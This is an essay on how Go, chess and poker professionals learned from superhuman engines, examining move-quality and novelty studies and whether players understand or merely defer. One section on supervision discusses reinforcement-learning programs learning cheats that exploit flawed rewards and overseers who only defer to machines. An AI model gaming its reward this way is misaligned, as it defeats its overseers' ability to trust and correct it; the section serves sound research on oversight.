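# How human players absorbed engine and solver strategies in chess, Go and poker

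## Engines, solvers and what it means to absorb a machine's play

Computer programs now play chess and Go better than any person, and they have beaten leading professionals at the forms of poker that researchers have tested. In chess and Go, an engine is a program that evaluates and chooses moves. In poker, a solver is a program that computes a strategy for a betting situation specified by its user. Professionals in all three games have studied with these programs for years, and many of them now make moves and bets that an earlier generation of teachers would have corrected. Game records show this change in play, but it is harder to find out how far players have come to believe that the new methods are good, and for what reasons.

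### What a move decides

In chess, two players with sixteen pieces each take turns moving, and the game ends in checkmate (an attack the king cannot escape), resignation or a draw. Players measure the strength of pieces in pawns, with a knight worth about three and a rook about five. Most moves between masters capture nothing but change which squares the pieces can reach, how safe the king is, and whose pawns will need defending twenty moves later. A player who gives up a pawn for such advantages may not know for an hour whether the trade was sound. Nothing in the game is hidden or random, so every position has a true result with best play, but for most positions nobody knows it. Before engines, players settled such questions by argument and by the results of games.

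Go players place stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture an opponent's stones by surrounding them. The player who encloses more territory wins. ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* gives about 250 possible moves a turn, against about 35 in chess. An early stone stakes a claim to points in the corner or to influence over the centre, which may become points much later. Since no one can calculate the game to its end, players rely on proverbs, good shapes and joseki, which are standard corner sequences that both sides regard as fair. That judgement of fairness is a shared opinion, so an engine's evaluation can contradict it.

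In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, five shared cards are dealt face up, and players bet between stages. Suppose all the cards are out, the pot holds $100, and a player with a hopeless hand bets $100. The bluff breaks even if the opponent folds half the time. The opponent, who must pay $100 for a chance at $200, needs to win one time in three to break even by calling. Because neither can see the other's cards, each reasons about the other's range, which is all the hands that person could hold given the betting so far, and how likely each one is. A player who always or never bluffs here is easy to exploit, so the sensible plan may be to bluff at random in a fixed proportion, which players call a mixed strategy. A solver looks for something close to equilibrium play, in which no player can profit by changing only their own strategy. The right decision can lose money for many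 nights, so players learn slowly from experience alone.

### What an engine shows its user

When AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat a leading professional in 2016, other players could see little besides its moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) describes heated debates among professionals trying to work out the reasons for those moves. DeepMind published fifty games that AlphaGo had played against itself, again with only the moves, and then retired the program.

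The tools that followed in late 2017 showed much more. When a Go player loads a finished game, coloured circles mark the moves that the engine rates as promising. Each circle contains the win rate after that move, as a percentage, and the display also shows the likely continuation. If the user tries another move, the win rate changes and the engine shows its reply, which may or may not refute the move. KataGo, a later open-source engine, adds an expected margin in points. Chess engines similarly show a ranked list of moves, with a score and a line of play for each. A poker solver instead shows a grid of hands with the frequency of each action. For example, it might bet a hand 60% of the time and check it the other 40%.

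Shin and colleagues say the Go tools display the engine's "reasoning process", but the tools show what follows from any move the user tries without explaining why it is good or bad. A human teacher would tell a pupil that her group is already strong and needs no help. The engine gives her a win rate of 47% for one move, 51% for another and fifteen moves of continuation, and she has to find the principle herself, if there is one that a person could state. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, warn that programs approach problems so differently from people that their methods may be uninterpretable and hard to learn from.

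### Win rate and win-rate loss

A win rate is an engine's estimate of a player's chance of winning from a position, not an observed frequency. A Go engine calculates it by combining search with a neural network trained largely on games the engine played against itself, so it describes roughly what would happen if two players of the engine's strength finished the game. Shin and colleagues use the phrase "win probability" because Go players do, but note that its exact meaning is subtler.

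Chess needs a further step. Stockfish, the best-known chess engine, scores positions in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. The playing site Lichess turns a score of $c$ centipawns into a percentage with a formula that simplifies to

$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

A level position gives 50%, a one-pawn advantage about 59%, and a three-pawn advantage about 75%. According to *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, an analysis posted on the same site, the curve is based on games by players rated 2300 on that site, so it underestimates how well a grandmaster would score with the same advantage in a slow game.

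So it matters whose chances a win rate describes. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a head start of two stones, worth roughly 18 points. He lost the first after his estimated win rate had briefly passed 99%, as IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports. That estimate may have been accurate for a second KataGo playing his side. In the second game he cut through the engine's central stones and won, although Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that fighting meant a lower win rate by KataGo's calculations. The win may not show that his judgement was better than the engine's estimate. In an interview, Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), he said of his forceful play in that game that he had been guessing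 at the size of his lead, and would have played more safely had he known it.

For judging a single decision, researchers use win-rate loss:

$$L = W_{\text{best}} - W_{\text{played}}$$

Here $W_{\text{best}}$ is the player's win rate after the engine's best move and $W_{\text{played}}$ is her win rate after the move she made. If the engine's move would leave her at 52% and her own move leaves her at 49.5%, the loss is 52 − 49.5 = 2.5 percentage points. Playing the engine's move would have made the loss zero, which is in principle the minimum. Lichess explains that a good move never raises a player's chances in the engine's estimate, because the estimate before the move is already based on the player making it.

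A loss of 2.5 points is an ordinary slip for a professional. Shin and colleagues, who call the same quantity the Human-AI Gap, computed it for about 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and early 2020, and found a mean of 3.49 points and a median of 1.68. They also checked that the gap is related to winning games between people. Leaving out the last part of each game, winners lost an average of 3.43 points a move and losers 3.88, a small difference but a very secure one because it is based on close to a million moves. A second check used a thirteen-year-old professional who confessed to taking an engine's help in an online match in 2020. She lost an average of 1.02 points a move over her first fifty moves in that match, against 2.35 in the rest of her career.

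The measure understates mistakes when the game is already lopsided. On the Lichess curve, a player who goes from level to a pawn down loses about nine points, while one who goes from ten pawns up to nine loses about one. An average loss therefore depends partly on how many lopsided positions it includes. The measure also uses the engine as the standard of quality. This is reasonable when the engine is far stronger than the players, but it means that a player who memorised a move scores as well as one who worked it out.

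### The main dates

- May 1997: Deep Blue, built by IBM, beats the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg put definitively superhuman chess somewhat later, by 2005.
- About 2015: the first commercial poker solvers, PioSolver among them, go on sale to ordinary players.
- March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake.
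- January 2017: Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beats four professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em.
- October 2017: Leela Zero appears, an open-source Go engine that anyone with suitable hardware can run. Other engines and study tools soon follow.
- December 2017 to December 2018: DeepMind publishes games in which AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing itself, beats Stockfish.
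- July 2019: Carnegie Mellon and Facebook announce that Pluribus has beaten professionals at six-player hold'em.

In all three games, machines that could win and machines that professionals could use at home to study arrived at different times. In chess the gap closed gradually as engines on personal computers improved. In Go it lasted about nineteen months. In poker the order was reversed, and professionals were already buying solvers before Libratus played its match.

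### Playing a move, understanding it, endorsing it

Ana is a hypothetical Go professional whose teachers told her never to make a certain early exchange in the corner, because it strengthens the opponent's stones. An engine rates the exchange two points better than the usual move, and the following season Ana plays it whenever she can.

Adoption means playing a method that a machine found, for whatever reason. A database of a player's games is enough to establish adoption, but it can't show why she plays that way.

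If a player can justify an exchange only by saying that the engine ranks it first, she is deferring, which means accepting the method on the machine's recommendation without understanding why it works. Her play would show this. She would drop the exchange as soon as a new version of the engine ranked it lower, and her win-rate loss would jump at the first reply outside the lines she had memorised.

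A player understands a method if she can say why it works and apply it in positions she has not studied. To test whether a Go player understands an exchange she learnt from an engine, one could take the engine away and show her twenty unfamiliar corners, ten where the exchange is good and ten where a nearby stone spoils it. The spoiled corners are the main test, because a player who has learnt only to play the exchange would get the other ten right without understanding it.

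Endorsement, judging a method good after consideration, is the hardest of the four to observe because players may use a method only to stay competitive. If all her rivals play the exchange and do well with it, Ana may have to play it too, even if she thinks it makes for worse Go. Better evidence would be what she teaches her pupils, what she plays when the result doesn't matter, and what she tells an interviewer she has no reason to please.

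Most combinations of these are possible. A poker professional may understand exactly why a solver bluffs with a given hand without endorsing the bluff against an opponent who never folds. A player who reasons that the engine's moves must be good because it beats everybody is harder to classify. She has considered the engine's record but not the move itself, so she is still deferring to the engine, though that may well be sensible.

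Real cases are seldom as clear as Ana's. In his second game against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo played a 53-move joseki in about five minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Nobody can work out 53 moves that quickly, so he was clearly drawing on study. But he seems to have known what the sequence was for, because he chose it over a simpler version, and it settled a quarter of the board and left the engine fewer chances to complicate the game. He told Seoul Shinmun that top players have memorised most of the engine's best moves, and that results go to whoever digests them and makes them their own. He may be right, but he has the best results, so the explanation flatters him. Checking it would require a test like the one with the twenty corners.

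### The supervision question

This matters to people who study how to supervise AI. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is rewarded for outcomes and can learn strategies that nobody understands. If the reward fails to capture what the designers wanted, some of those strategies will be cheats that score well. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose rewarding each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will prove, given without looking at what the step later led to. Training then gives the program no incentive to build up a cheat over several steps, although a one-step cheat remains possible. The program will also fail to learn very good strategies that people can't understand. AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to reach this way, because its foresight surprised people. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend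 the method for current systems. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) raises a similar worry about automated science, where an overseer who judges experiments purely on procedure may be too restrictive to discover anything. How much is lost depends partly on the overseers. If they come to understand and endorse better methods that they did not invent, they will approve more good steps and less will be lost. If they only learn to defer, they will approve whatever the machine proposes, and their approval will offer no protection. Board games are a favourable, perhaps too favourable, place to study which of these happens. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the reward in Go is perfectly specified, so a baffling move that wins really was good, whereas a baffling plan that scores well under a flawed reward may only have exploited the flaw.

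## The quality and novelty of professional Go moves since 1950

Records of professional Go games go back centuries, so researchers can judge moves from before and after engines arrived by the same standard. For *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to score about 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taken from the commercial archive Games of Go on Disk. They started with 1950 because the modern rules date from that year, according to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*. They used only the first sixty moves of each game because two of them had found, in the 2020 study of Korean professionals, that learning from engines was concentrated early in the game. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each move, or 58 billion altogether.

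### Scoring moves and dating novelties

The study's Decision Quality Index (DQI) is win-rate loss turned upside down, so that higher numbers are better:

$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (W_{\text{best}} - W_{\text{played}})$$

A move that KataGo rates as highly as its own choice scores 100. The Novelty Index measures how early a game leaves the recorded past. A novel move is the first move in a game that makes its sequence unlike any earlier recorded game, and if it is move number $n$, then

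$$\text{Novelty Index} = 60 - n$$

The table below shows the opening of a hypothetical game. Earlier professionals had played the same first four moves in the same order, but none had continued with move 5, which Black plays. Each win rate is for the player whose turn it is.

| Move | Player | Win rate after engine's move | Win rate after actual move | DQI | Sequence in earlier games? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
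| 1 | Black | 48.0 | 48.0 | 100.0 | yes |
| 2 | White | 52.0 | 51.5 | 99.5 | yes |
| 3 | Black | 48.5 | 48.1 | 99.6 | yes |
| 4 | White | 51.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 | yes |
| 5 | Black | 48.1 | 46.1 | 98.0 | no |
| 6 | White | 53.9 | 52.9 | 99.0 | no |

Move 5 is the novel move, so the Novelty Index of this game is 60 − 5 = 55. Move 6 also produces a sequence nobody has seen, but only the first departure counts. If the players had followed an old game for twenty moves, the index would have been 39. A high index does not in itself indicate good play, since a blunder can also be novel, and Black's move 5 is the worst of the six moves in this game.

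Black averages 99.2 over her three moves and White 99.5. White's win rate has risen from 52.0 to 52.9, which equals Black's total loss of 2.4 points minus White's total loss of 1.5. This relationship matters later, when we consider whether an engine's evaluations can be trusted.

### Flat for 66 years, then a rise

To get a trend, Shin and colleagues took each player's median DQI in each year and split it into a part for the player, a part for the year and a remainder:

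$$q_{it} = \alpha_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the usual level of player $i$, and $\tau_t$ is the effect of year $t$ compared with 1950. The year effects stayed nearly level until 2016 and climbed steeply after 2016–17, although the researchers had expected a gradual rise over the decades. ZME Science reports yearly values between roughly −0.2 and 0.2 before 2016, and above 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. These must be differences from the baseline, because the index itself is not far below 100.

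Professionals in 2015 may have been stronger than those in 1950, even though the year effects are flat over that period. Since $\alpha_i$ absorbs each player's general level, the year effects measure only how players changed relative to themselves. If every generation played a full point better than the one before, but nobody improved during a career, the year effects would be zero throughout. For the same reason, strong newcomers replacing weaker veterans could not have produced the rise after 2016, so it shows that people who were already professionals started making better moves.

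Some evidence points to a slow improvement between generations. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) describes work in which researchers replayed 300 years of human games through an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. The engine's choices matched the human moves more often in more recent games, and agreement rose steeply from 2017.

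A separate group led by Sukwoong Choi found a similar pattern in move quality. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that quality in Choi's data held fairly steady until a free engine appeared, which it dates to early 2017. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two points higher than before the engine. That is nearly three times the gain ZME Science reports for the other study, so the direction and approximate date of the change are better established than its size.

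### What happened to novel moves

The Novelty Index drifted downwards for decades, then jumped after 2016–17. A gradual decline is expected because each new game adds its sequence to the record, so later players have to go further into a game before they do something unrecorded. After the jump, professionals were leaving known sequences earlier, even though there were more of them to follow. ZME Science reports that 63% of games contained novel play in 2015 and 88% in 2018. Those percentages must use a stricter definition of novelty, since 99% of opening sequences become novel by move 21, but they give a rough idea of how fast play changed.

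Shin and colleagues then asked whether novel moves were any good. They fitted

$$\text{DQI} = \beta_1\,\text{After} + \beta_2\,\text{Novel} + \beta_3\,(\text{After} \times \text{Novel}) + \text{controls}$$

"After" is 1 for moves made since superhuman engines arrived and 0 for earlier ones. "Novel" is 1 for the novel move of a game and 0 for every other move. The controls allow for who was playing and for the move number, so a novel move doesn't look better merely because it now comes earlier, when good moves are easier to find. The estimates are $\beta_1 = 0.598$, $\beta_2 = -0.608$ and $\beta_3 = 0.515$, all in percentage points of win rate and all with standard errors of about 0.02 or less. Taking ordinary moves before engines as zero, they give these averages:

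| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 | +0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | +1.113 |

Before engines, novel moves, those that departed from previously recorded games, were on average about 0.6 of a point worse than other moves. Afterwards they were only 0.09 worse (0.608 − 0.515), having improved nearly twice as much as other moves. Scientific American's report that novel moves had come to contribute more to decision quality than known ones is therefore right about the improvement, but not about the moves' average quality.

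A gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to 18 points over the first sixty moves, of which each player makes thirty. If a professional playing at the later average started level against one playing at the earlier average, KataGo's estimate of the first player's chance of winning would be roughly 68% after sixty moves. This calculation is rough, and a lead of that size would be less secure between people than between engines.

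The study's title attributes the improvement to "increasing novelty", but the regression offers little support for the idea that novelty improved play directly. Each game has one novel move among sixty. The extra gain on that move, averaged over all sixty, is 0.515 / 60, or about 0.009 of a point, out of a total rise of about 0.607. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came on moves classed as not novel in the regression.

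However, the regression's "other" category includes moves from both before and after the novel move. Once a game departs from the recorded games, every later position is also new, and most games depart early, so at least 39 of the first sixty moves in a typical game come after the novel move. The regression therefore compares the novel move with all the others, rather than traditional play with new play. Novelty could still have mattered a good deal, for instance if players who left the old sequences avoided the weak moves in them. The researchers have not established that engines increased novelty, or that novelty then improved play, and they list this among their open questions.

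### How much of it could be memory?

A professional could raise both indices by memorising engine moves and repeating them in tournaments. Shin and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways.

The researchers started by excluding the roughly 40% of moves in the archive that matched KataGo's first choice, then recalculated the trend from the other 60%. The quality of these moves still rose after 2016, which memorising KataGo's first choices alone would not explain.

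This reasoning has two gaps. First, study tools mark several promising moves, and different engines prefer different ones, so a player who has memorised KataGo's second choice, or Leela Zero's first, counts as disagreeing with KataGo while scoring almost 100. Second, the average covers only moves that disagree with the engine, so it improves when bad moves turn into matches. For example, a player might disagree with the engine on six moves, with losses of 1, 1, 2, 2, 6 and 6 points, an average of 3. She then memorises the right answers to her two six-point mistakes and changes nothing else. Those two moves now match the engine and drop out of the calculation, so her average loss falls to 1.5, although she plays the other four moves exactly as before. How much of the rise comes from this effect depends on how many bad moves turned into matches, and the steep increase in agreement since 2017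 suggests that some did.

Professionals since 1950, most of whom never saw a superhuman engine, matched an engine's choices in about 40% of their first sixty moves, so a similar rate today isn't by itself evidence of copying. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* (2026) describes professionals who train daily with KataGo and replicate its moves, and mentions that Shin Jin-seo matches the engine over 37% of the time. The two figures may cover different stretches of the game and different engine settings, so comparing them doesn't show whether Shin copies more or less than his predecessors did.

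More than half of all novel moves come before move 10, and by move 21 nearly every game is in a position that nobody has recorded before. The researchers argue that memorising the best move for such positions would be practically impossible, so a player relying on memory should improve in the first twenty moves and not much after that. They divided the sixty moves into blocks of ten and found improvement in moves 21 to 50 as well as in the first twenty, which seems to rule out the idea that players were replaying whole games from memory.

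But Go players usually memorise joseki rather than whole boards, and a joseki can turn up at move 30 on a board that is otherwise unlike anything in the archive. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes two games, from 1916 and 2017, that diverge at the fourth move. The same five-move sequence then appears in the same corner of both, starting at the eighth move in one and the tenth in the other. Much longer joseki, such as Shin Jin-seo's 53-move sequence against KataGo, can carry memorised play well past move 21.

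The 2023 study reports gains up to move 50 but does not claim any for moves 51 to 60. In their 2020 study, which followed games to the end, Shin and colleagues found a marked improvement in moves 1 to 50 and none in moves 51 to 140, although professionals fall furthest short of the engine in the middle game and so have the most to gain there. They suggest that middle-game positions may be too complex, and vary too much from one game to the next, for players to discover or learn new principles from them. They may well be right, but if players had absorbed general ideas, such as which groups are strong and which need help, one might expect those ideas to help at move 70 too. Memorised patterns would produce roughly this result, with improvement fading as standard sequences run out.

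Another test examined how players replied to an opponent's mistakes. If both players have memorised the engine's line and one of them leaves it, the other has to think for herself. In the researchers' example, each side takes a corner with the engine's preferred move, Black then takes a third corner when the engine would have played elsewhere, and the researchers score White's reply. Replies of this kind also improved after 2016, so players had learned more than a single line of best moves. They may still have memorised the replies, because any study tool shows how to answer an inferior move when the user tries it, and the likeliest inferior moves are the traditional ones that opponents had played for years. Departures from the engine's line also tend to come early, where preparation is easiest. If each move had an independent 40% chance of matching the engine, only about one game in forty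 would still be on its line after four moves. The true rate is probably higher in the opening, but long runs of matches must be uncommon.

Shin and colleagues also recalculated the Novelty Index using only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and these too had begun to appear earlier in the game. The early novelties were therefore not all copies of KataGo's first choice, but they might still be a side effect of copying. If one professional copies an unusual engine move at move 6, the move is no longer novel when the next hundred players repeat it. But it leads to positions with hardly any recorded games, so almost any reply at move 7 or 8 will be new. A few copied moves could therefore produce a large number of early novelties, many of them ordinary moves that no engine recommended.

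As a last check, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the archive, dated them just before superhuman engines appeared, and recalculated which moves were novel. Any move that players had copied from those games would no longer count as novel. The novelty trend hardly changed. However, the check may have missed some copied moves. At sixty moves a game, the added moves amount to about 10,000 games, compared with some 98,000 human games. Professionals also study positions from their own games, which an engine playing against itself may never reach.

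Given this evidence, professionals had probably learned many local sequences and replies and were using their existing judgement to adapt them to new boards, rather than reproducing the engine's top moves in order. That involves some understanding, but the tests can't measure how much.

### An engine as the judge

KataGo both chooses the best move and grades the human one, so a "better" move might be little more than one that is more like KataGo's. Professionals who train heavily with engines would come to play like KataGo whether or not that helped them beat each other.

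In 2020, Shin and colleagues found that winners averaged 3.43 points a move over the first 150 moves, and losers 3.88. This gap is a partial answer, as engines played no part in deciding who won those games.

How much this proves depends on the bookkeeping from the invented game above. A player's win rate falls by the points she loses on her own moves and rises by the points her opponent loses. Over the first 150 moves, then,

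$$\text{loser's total loss} - \text{winner's total loss} \approx W_{\text{winner}}(150) - 50$$

where $W_{\text{winner}}(150)$ is the engine's estimate for the eventual winner after move 150. Each side makes 75 moves, and 75 × (3.88 − 3.43) is about 34. So the finding amounts to saying that by move 150 the engine gave the eventual winner, on average, roughly an 84% chance. That is a real success for the engine, which could tell who was ahead in a human game. It is less informative about the opening, where the improvement took place. An engine with eccentric tastes in the first fifty moves could still recognise a won position a hundred moves later. A closer test would be whether players who lose less win rate in the first fifty moves go on to win more often.

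The long history of agreement is perhaps a better reply to the objection. For most of those 300 years, players had no engine to imitate and were only trying to beat one another, yet their choices still moved towards the engine's. Beheim also notes that engines trained without any human games arrived at many of the same families of opening as people had, when they could have shown that human openings were wrong all along. This makes it likely that KataGo's preferences mostly reflect what wins. That may not be true of every small preference, however, and the improvement since 2017 consists of a great many small preferences.

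### What else changed

The 2023 study has no control group. It compares professionals before and after 2016–17, so anything else that changed the game in those years would affect the same figures. The timing does make some other explanations less likely. From the early 1990s, online servers let players around the world practise together and digital archives gave them each other's games, yet the year effects stayed level throughout the period. More information and more practice partners do not seem to have been enough. Comparisons with players who had no access to engines are better evidence. They also bear on which development mattered, a question this study leaves open because it treats everything from AlphaGo's victory to the open-source engines of late 2017 as one event. In *Unleashing human potential*, a later article for his university, Shin credits AlphaGo with sparking progress even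 though it was a "black box", but his own 2020 study had found hardly any improvement until players could examine an engine's analysis.

### Game records after 2021

Later researchers have studied game records using measures other than move quality. Beheim, who studies how cultures change, used a July 2024 edition of the same archive and kept 118,348 games between people, going back to 1600. He looked mainly at the first two moves. Only 256 different pairs appear in the records if mirror images and rotations count as the same, and the eight most popular account for 90% of games.

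He measured how fast openings were changing by comparing the popularity of these pairs from one year to the next. The measure is zero when the proportions stay the same and grows as they diverge. It spiked in 2018, then fell back to its level before AlphaGo, and the same happened for moves 3 to 5. He also mapped whole openings by their similarity up to move 50 and found some small expansions after 2016 but no new clusters. In the 1930s, by contrast, young Japanese professionals played many openings that nobody had tried before, most of which later fell out of use.

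This is compatible with the jump in the Novelty Index, because a new eighth move in an old opening raises the index but doesn't affect Beheim's measure, which covers only the first two moves. Engines seem to have changed many of the smaller branches and few of the main ones. Beheim's measure compares neighbouring years, so it falls once players settle on any set of openings, old or new. Its fall after 2018 therefore doesn't mean that players went back to their old habits.

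There are signs that professionals settled on fewer standard patterns after engines arrived. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 15 million moves from nearly 70,000 professional games between 2003 and 2021. It defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves within one quarter of the board. Professionals created new patterns and changed which ones they used, but their choices also became concentrated on fewer patterns, especially among the most skilled players. New discoveries can therefore make play less varied if everybody adopts the same ones.

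Engines may not be the only cause of the narrowing. In Beheim's data, the variety of opening pairs was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's match. Variety had been falling while professionals who once played in many small circles merged into a few large ones, where a good idea spreads quickly and alternatives disappear. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) cites this pattern to caution that anyone who attributes convergence to AI has to separate the engine's effect from that of the networks through which its moves spread.

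*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) is the most recent extension and covers professional games from 1980 to 2026. The researchers used KataGo's predictions of who will end up owning each point on the board to calculate how strongly the fate of one area depends on the fate of others. They call the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these dependencies strategic tension. It is low when the board has broken up into separate local positions and high when a single move would shift ownership in several places. Since engines arrived, professionals have sustained more tension than before, closer to the engines' level.

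Tension usually falls as people get better at Go, because they replace messy local fights with efficient play across the whole board. Among professionals it rose after 2016, which suggests that they adopted something particular to the way engines play rather than just improving in the usual way. Players can't memorise a degree of tension, but memorising engine openings might raise it by accident, since these would lead to the kind of positions found in engine play. Tension is also calculated with KataGo, so it shares the weakness of the Decision Quality Index.

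### Players' reasons for changing

None of these measures can show whether professionals endorse the engine's moves, since a player who dislikes the moves gets the same DQI for playing them as one who admires them. Shin and colleagues open their paper with Lee Sedol's remark, after his defeat in 2016, that AlphaGo's play had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. Such doubt is a step towards endorsing better moves, but game records show only that players stopped making the old ones.

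In 1996, long before professionals studied with engines, Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move in a popular opening. According to Beheim, the move had been gaining ground for years and had a respectable record of wins, but it vanished from professional play soon after his criticism. Its disappearance doesn't show why professionals dropped it. Some may have gone through his reasons and agreed, while others may have deferred to him as people now defer to engines.

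Players may also have abandoned good moves because they had no such authority to consult. Shin and colleagues noticed a small rise in the quality of the first ten moves in the 1980s, followed by a decline. They speculate that professionals may have found better openings in those years and then dropped them because they couldn't fully appreciate why the openings were good.

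## What chess game records show about decades of play with engines

Chess game records show what happens when machines overtake their users slowly. Chess players had nearly three decades to go from having no useful engine to having one far stronger than themselves, a change that took under two years in Go. *Computers and chess masters* dates the first commercial chess computers to 1977, when they were too weak to be much use to the best players. Engines on public sale matched the top humans between 2002 and 2006 by Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on game results. Stockfish is now rated about 700 points above Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history, who could expect to win perhaps one game in a thousand against it.

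### Accuracy since 1890

Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, judged the moves of world champions and their opponents by comparing them with an engine's. According to the World Economic Forum's *This study of 1.6 million chess moves found the age we hit* (2020), the study covered over 24,000 games from 1890 to 2014, and performance rose throughout the twentieth century, more steeply from the 1990s. For most of that time nobody could study with an engine, so the earlier improvement must have had causes other than imitating engines.

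Strittmatter and his co-authors mainly studied how performance changes with age. It rises steeply until the early twenties, peaks at around 35 and declines after 45, and over the decades this whole profile has shifted towards younger ages. They link the shift to cohort effects rather than period effects. A period effect changes the performance of everyone playing at the time, while a cohort effect is limited to people born in certain years and appears in elite chess only once they reach that level. The rise in Go after 2016 was a period effect, since established professionals improved. In chess, younger generations seem to have gained experience faster, which the researchers tentatively attribute to digital training.

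In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci followed three groups from 1985 to 2021: the world's top twenty players, the top twenty under 20, and the top twenty over 65. They used the engine Stockfish to check moves 11 to 60 of these players' serious games, 11.6 million moves including those of their opponents. The world's top twenty played at a steady level until the mid to late 1990s, improved until the early 2010s, then levelled off and dipped slightly at the end. A statistical test found no abrupt change in their accuracy, but it found one among the juniors around 1999, followed by further steady gains. The record age for becoming a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, fell in the same period. Bobby Fischer's record of 15 years and 6 months lasted from 1958 to 1991, and by 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months.

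This fits the cohort explanation, because juniors in 1999 were still learning the game when strong engines reached home computers. But the internet and large game databases reached them at about the same time, and the data can't separate the effects of the three. The Go figures stayed flat when online servers and archives arrived, but they could have done so even if a new generation started out better, so they are of limited help here.

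The researchers also found that the top twenty's accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the strength of the best engine available each year. This does not by itself show that stronger engines improved human play, because both quantities rose over most of the same 37 years, and accuracy would also correlate with many other things that rose in that period.

The size of the improvement depends on whose games are in the sample. Between about 1995 and 2010, the share of moves matching the engine's first choice rose by over 8% among the world champions and opponents Strittmatter studied, but by only about 2% among the top twenty players. The top twenty is a broader group and includes the same kind of player every year. World champions are few, so a change of champion, or in his usual opponents, can shift the champions' figure substantially.

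Memory may also account for some of the gain. Bilalić and his co-authors left out the first ten moves because players at this level know them by heart. But Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, put the end of established opening theory at roughly move 20. A player who prepares with an engine can therefore still be repeating memorized moves for about ten moves after the analysis begins. The Go researchers were able to look for improvement in later blocks of moves, and a similar breakdown would help here.

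### Errors in world championship matches

*AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (Anbarci and Ismail, 2022) proposes settling tied chess matches by measuring how much advantage each player gave away. The measure is similar to win-rate loss, but it is expressed in pawns and added up over a game. Anbarci and Ismail used Stockfish to apply it to nine tied world championship matches. The table divides their totals by the number of games because the matches differ in length.

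| Match | Games | Pawns lost per game, average of both players | Pawns lost per game, more accurate player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 Lasker–Schlechter | 10 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| 1951 Botvinnik–Bronstein | 24 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| 1954 Botvinnik–Smyslov | 24 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 1987 Kasparov–Karpov | 24 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 2004 Kramnik–Leko | 14 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 2006 Kramnik–Topalov | 12 | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| 2012 Anand–Gelfand | 12 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
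| 2016 Carlsen–Karjakin | 12 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2018 Carlsen–Caruana | 12 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The averages are erratic because one move can distort the figure for a whole match. In the first analysis of the 1987 match, Stockfish misjudged a position so badly that Karpov's next move appeared to gain him about 200 pawns, and the researchers had to repeat the analysis with a deeper search. A single extreme value has less effect on the last column, which falls from about five or six pawns a game in the three matches up to 1954 to between 1.6 and 3.5 in the five from 2004 onwards.

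Anbarci and Ismail interpret the decline as a sign that top players now play more like engines. They may be right, but Kasparov and Karpov were nearly as accurate in 1987, when they had no engine worth consulting, as the finalists of 2012 and 2016. Only in the 2018 match were both players clearly more accurate than Kasparov and Karpov, losing an average of about four hundredths of a pawn per move. All twelve games of that match were drawn. Players have fewer chances to make mistakes in quiet games and less time to accumulate losses in short ones, so a low total doesn't always mean that they solved harder problems.

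### AlphaZero and the rook's pawn

Chess players had a second, more sudden encounter with machine play through AlphaZero. DeepMind released ten of its games against Stockfish in December 2017 and another 200 a year later. In several of them, AlphaZero sacrificed pawns and even pieces for a lasting initiative, which forced Stockfish to keep responding to its plans. Nielsen (2019), who headed Carlsen's team of analysts, recalls in *When Magnus met AlphaZero* that most experts would have thought this impossible against Stockfish.

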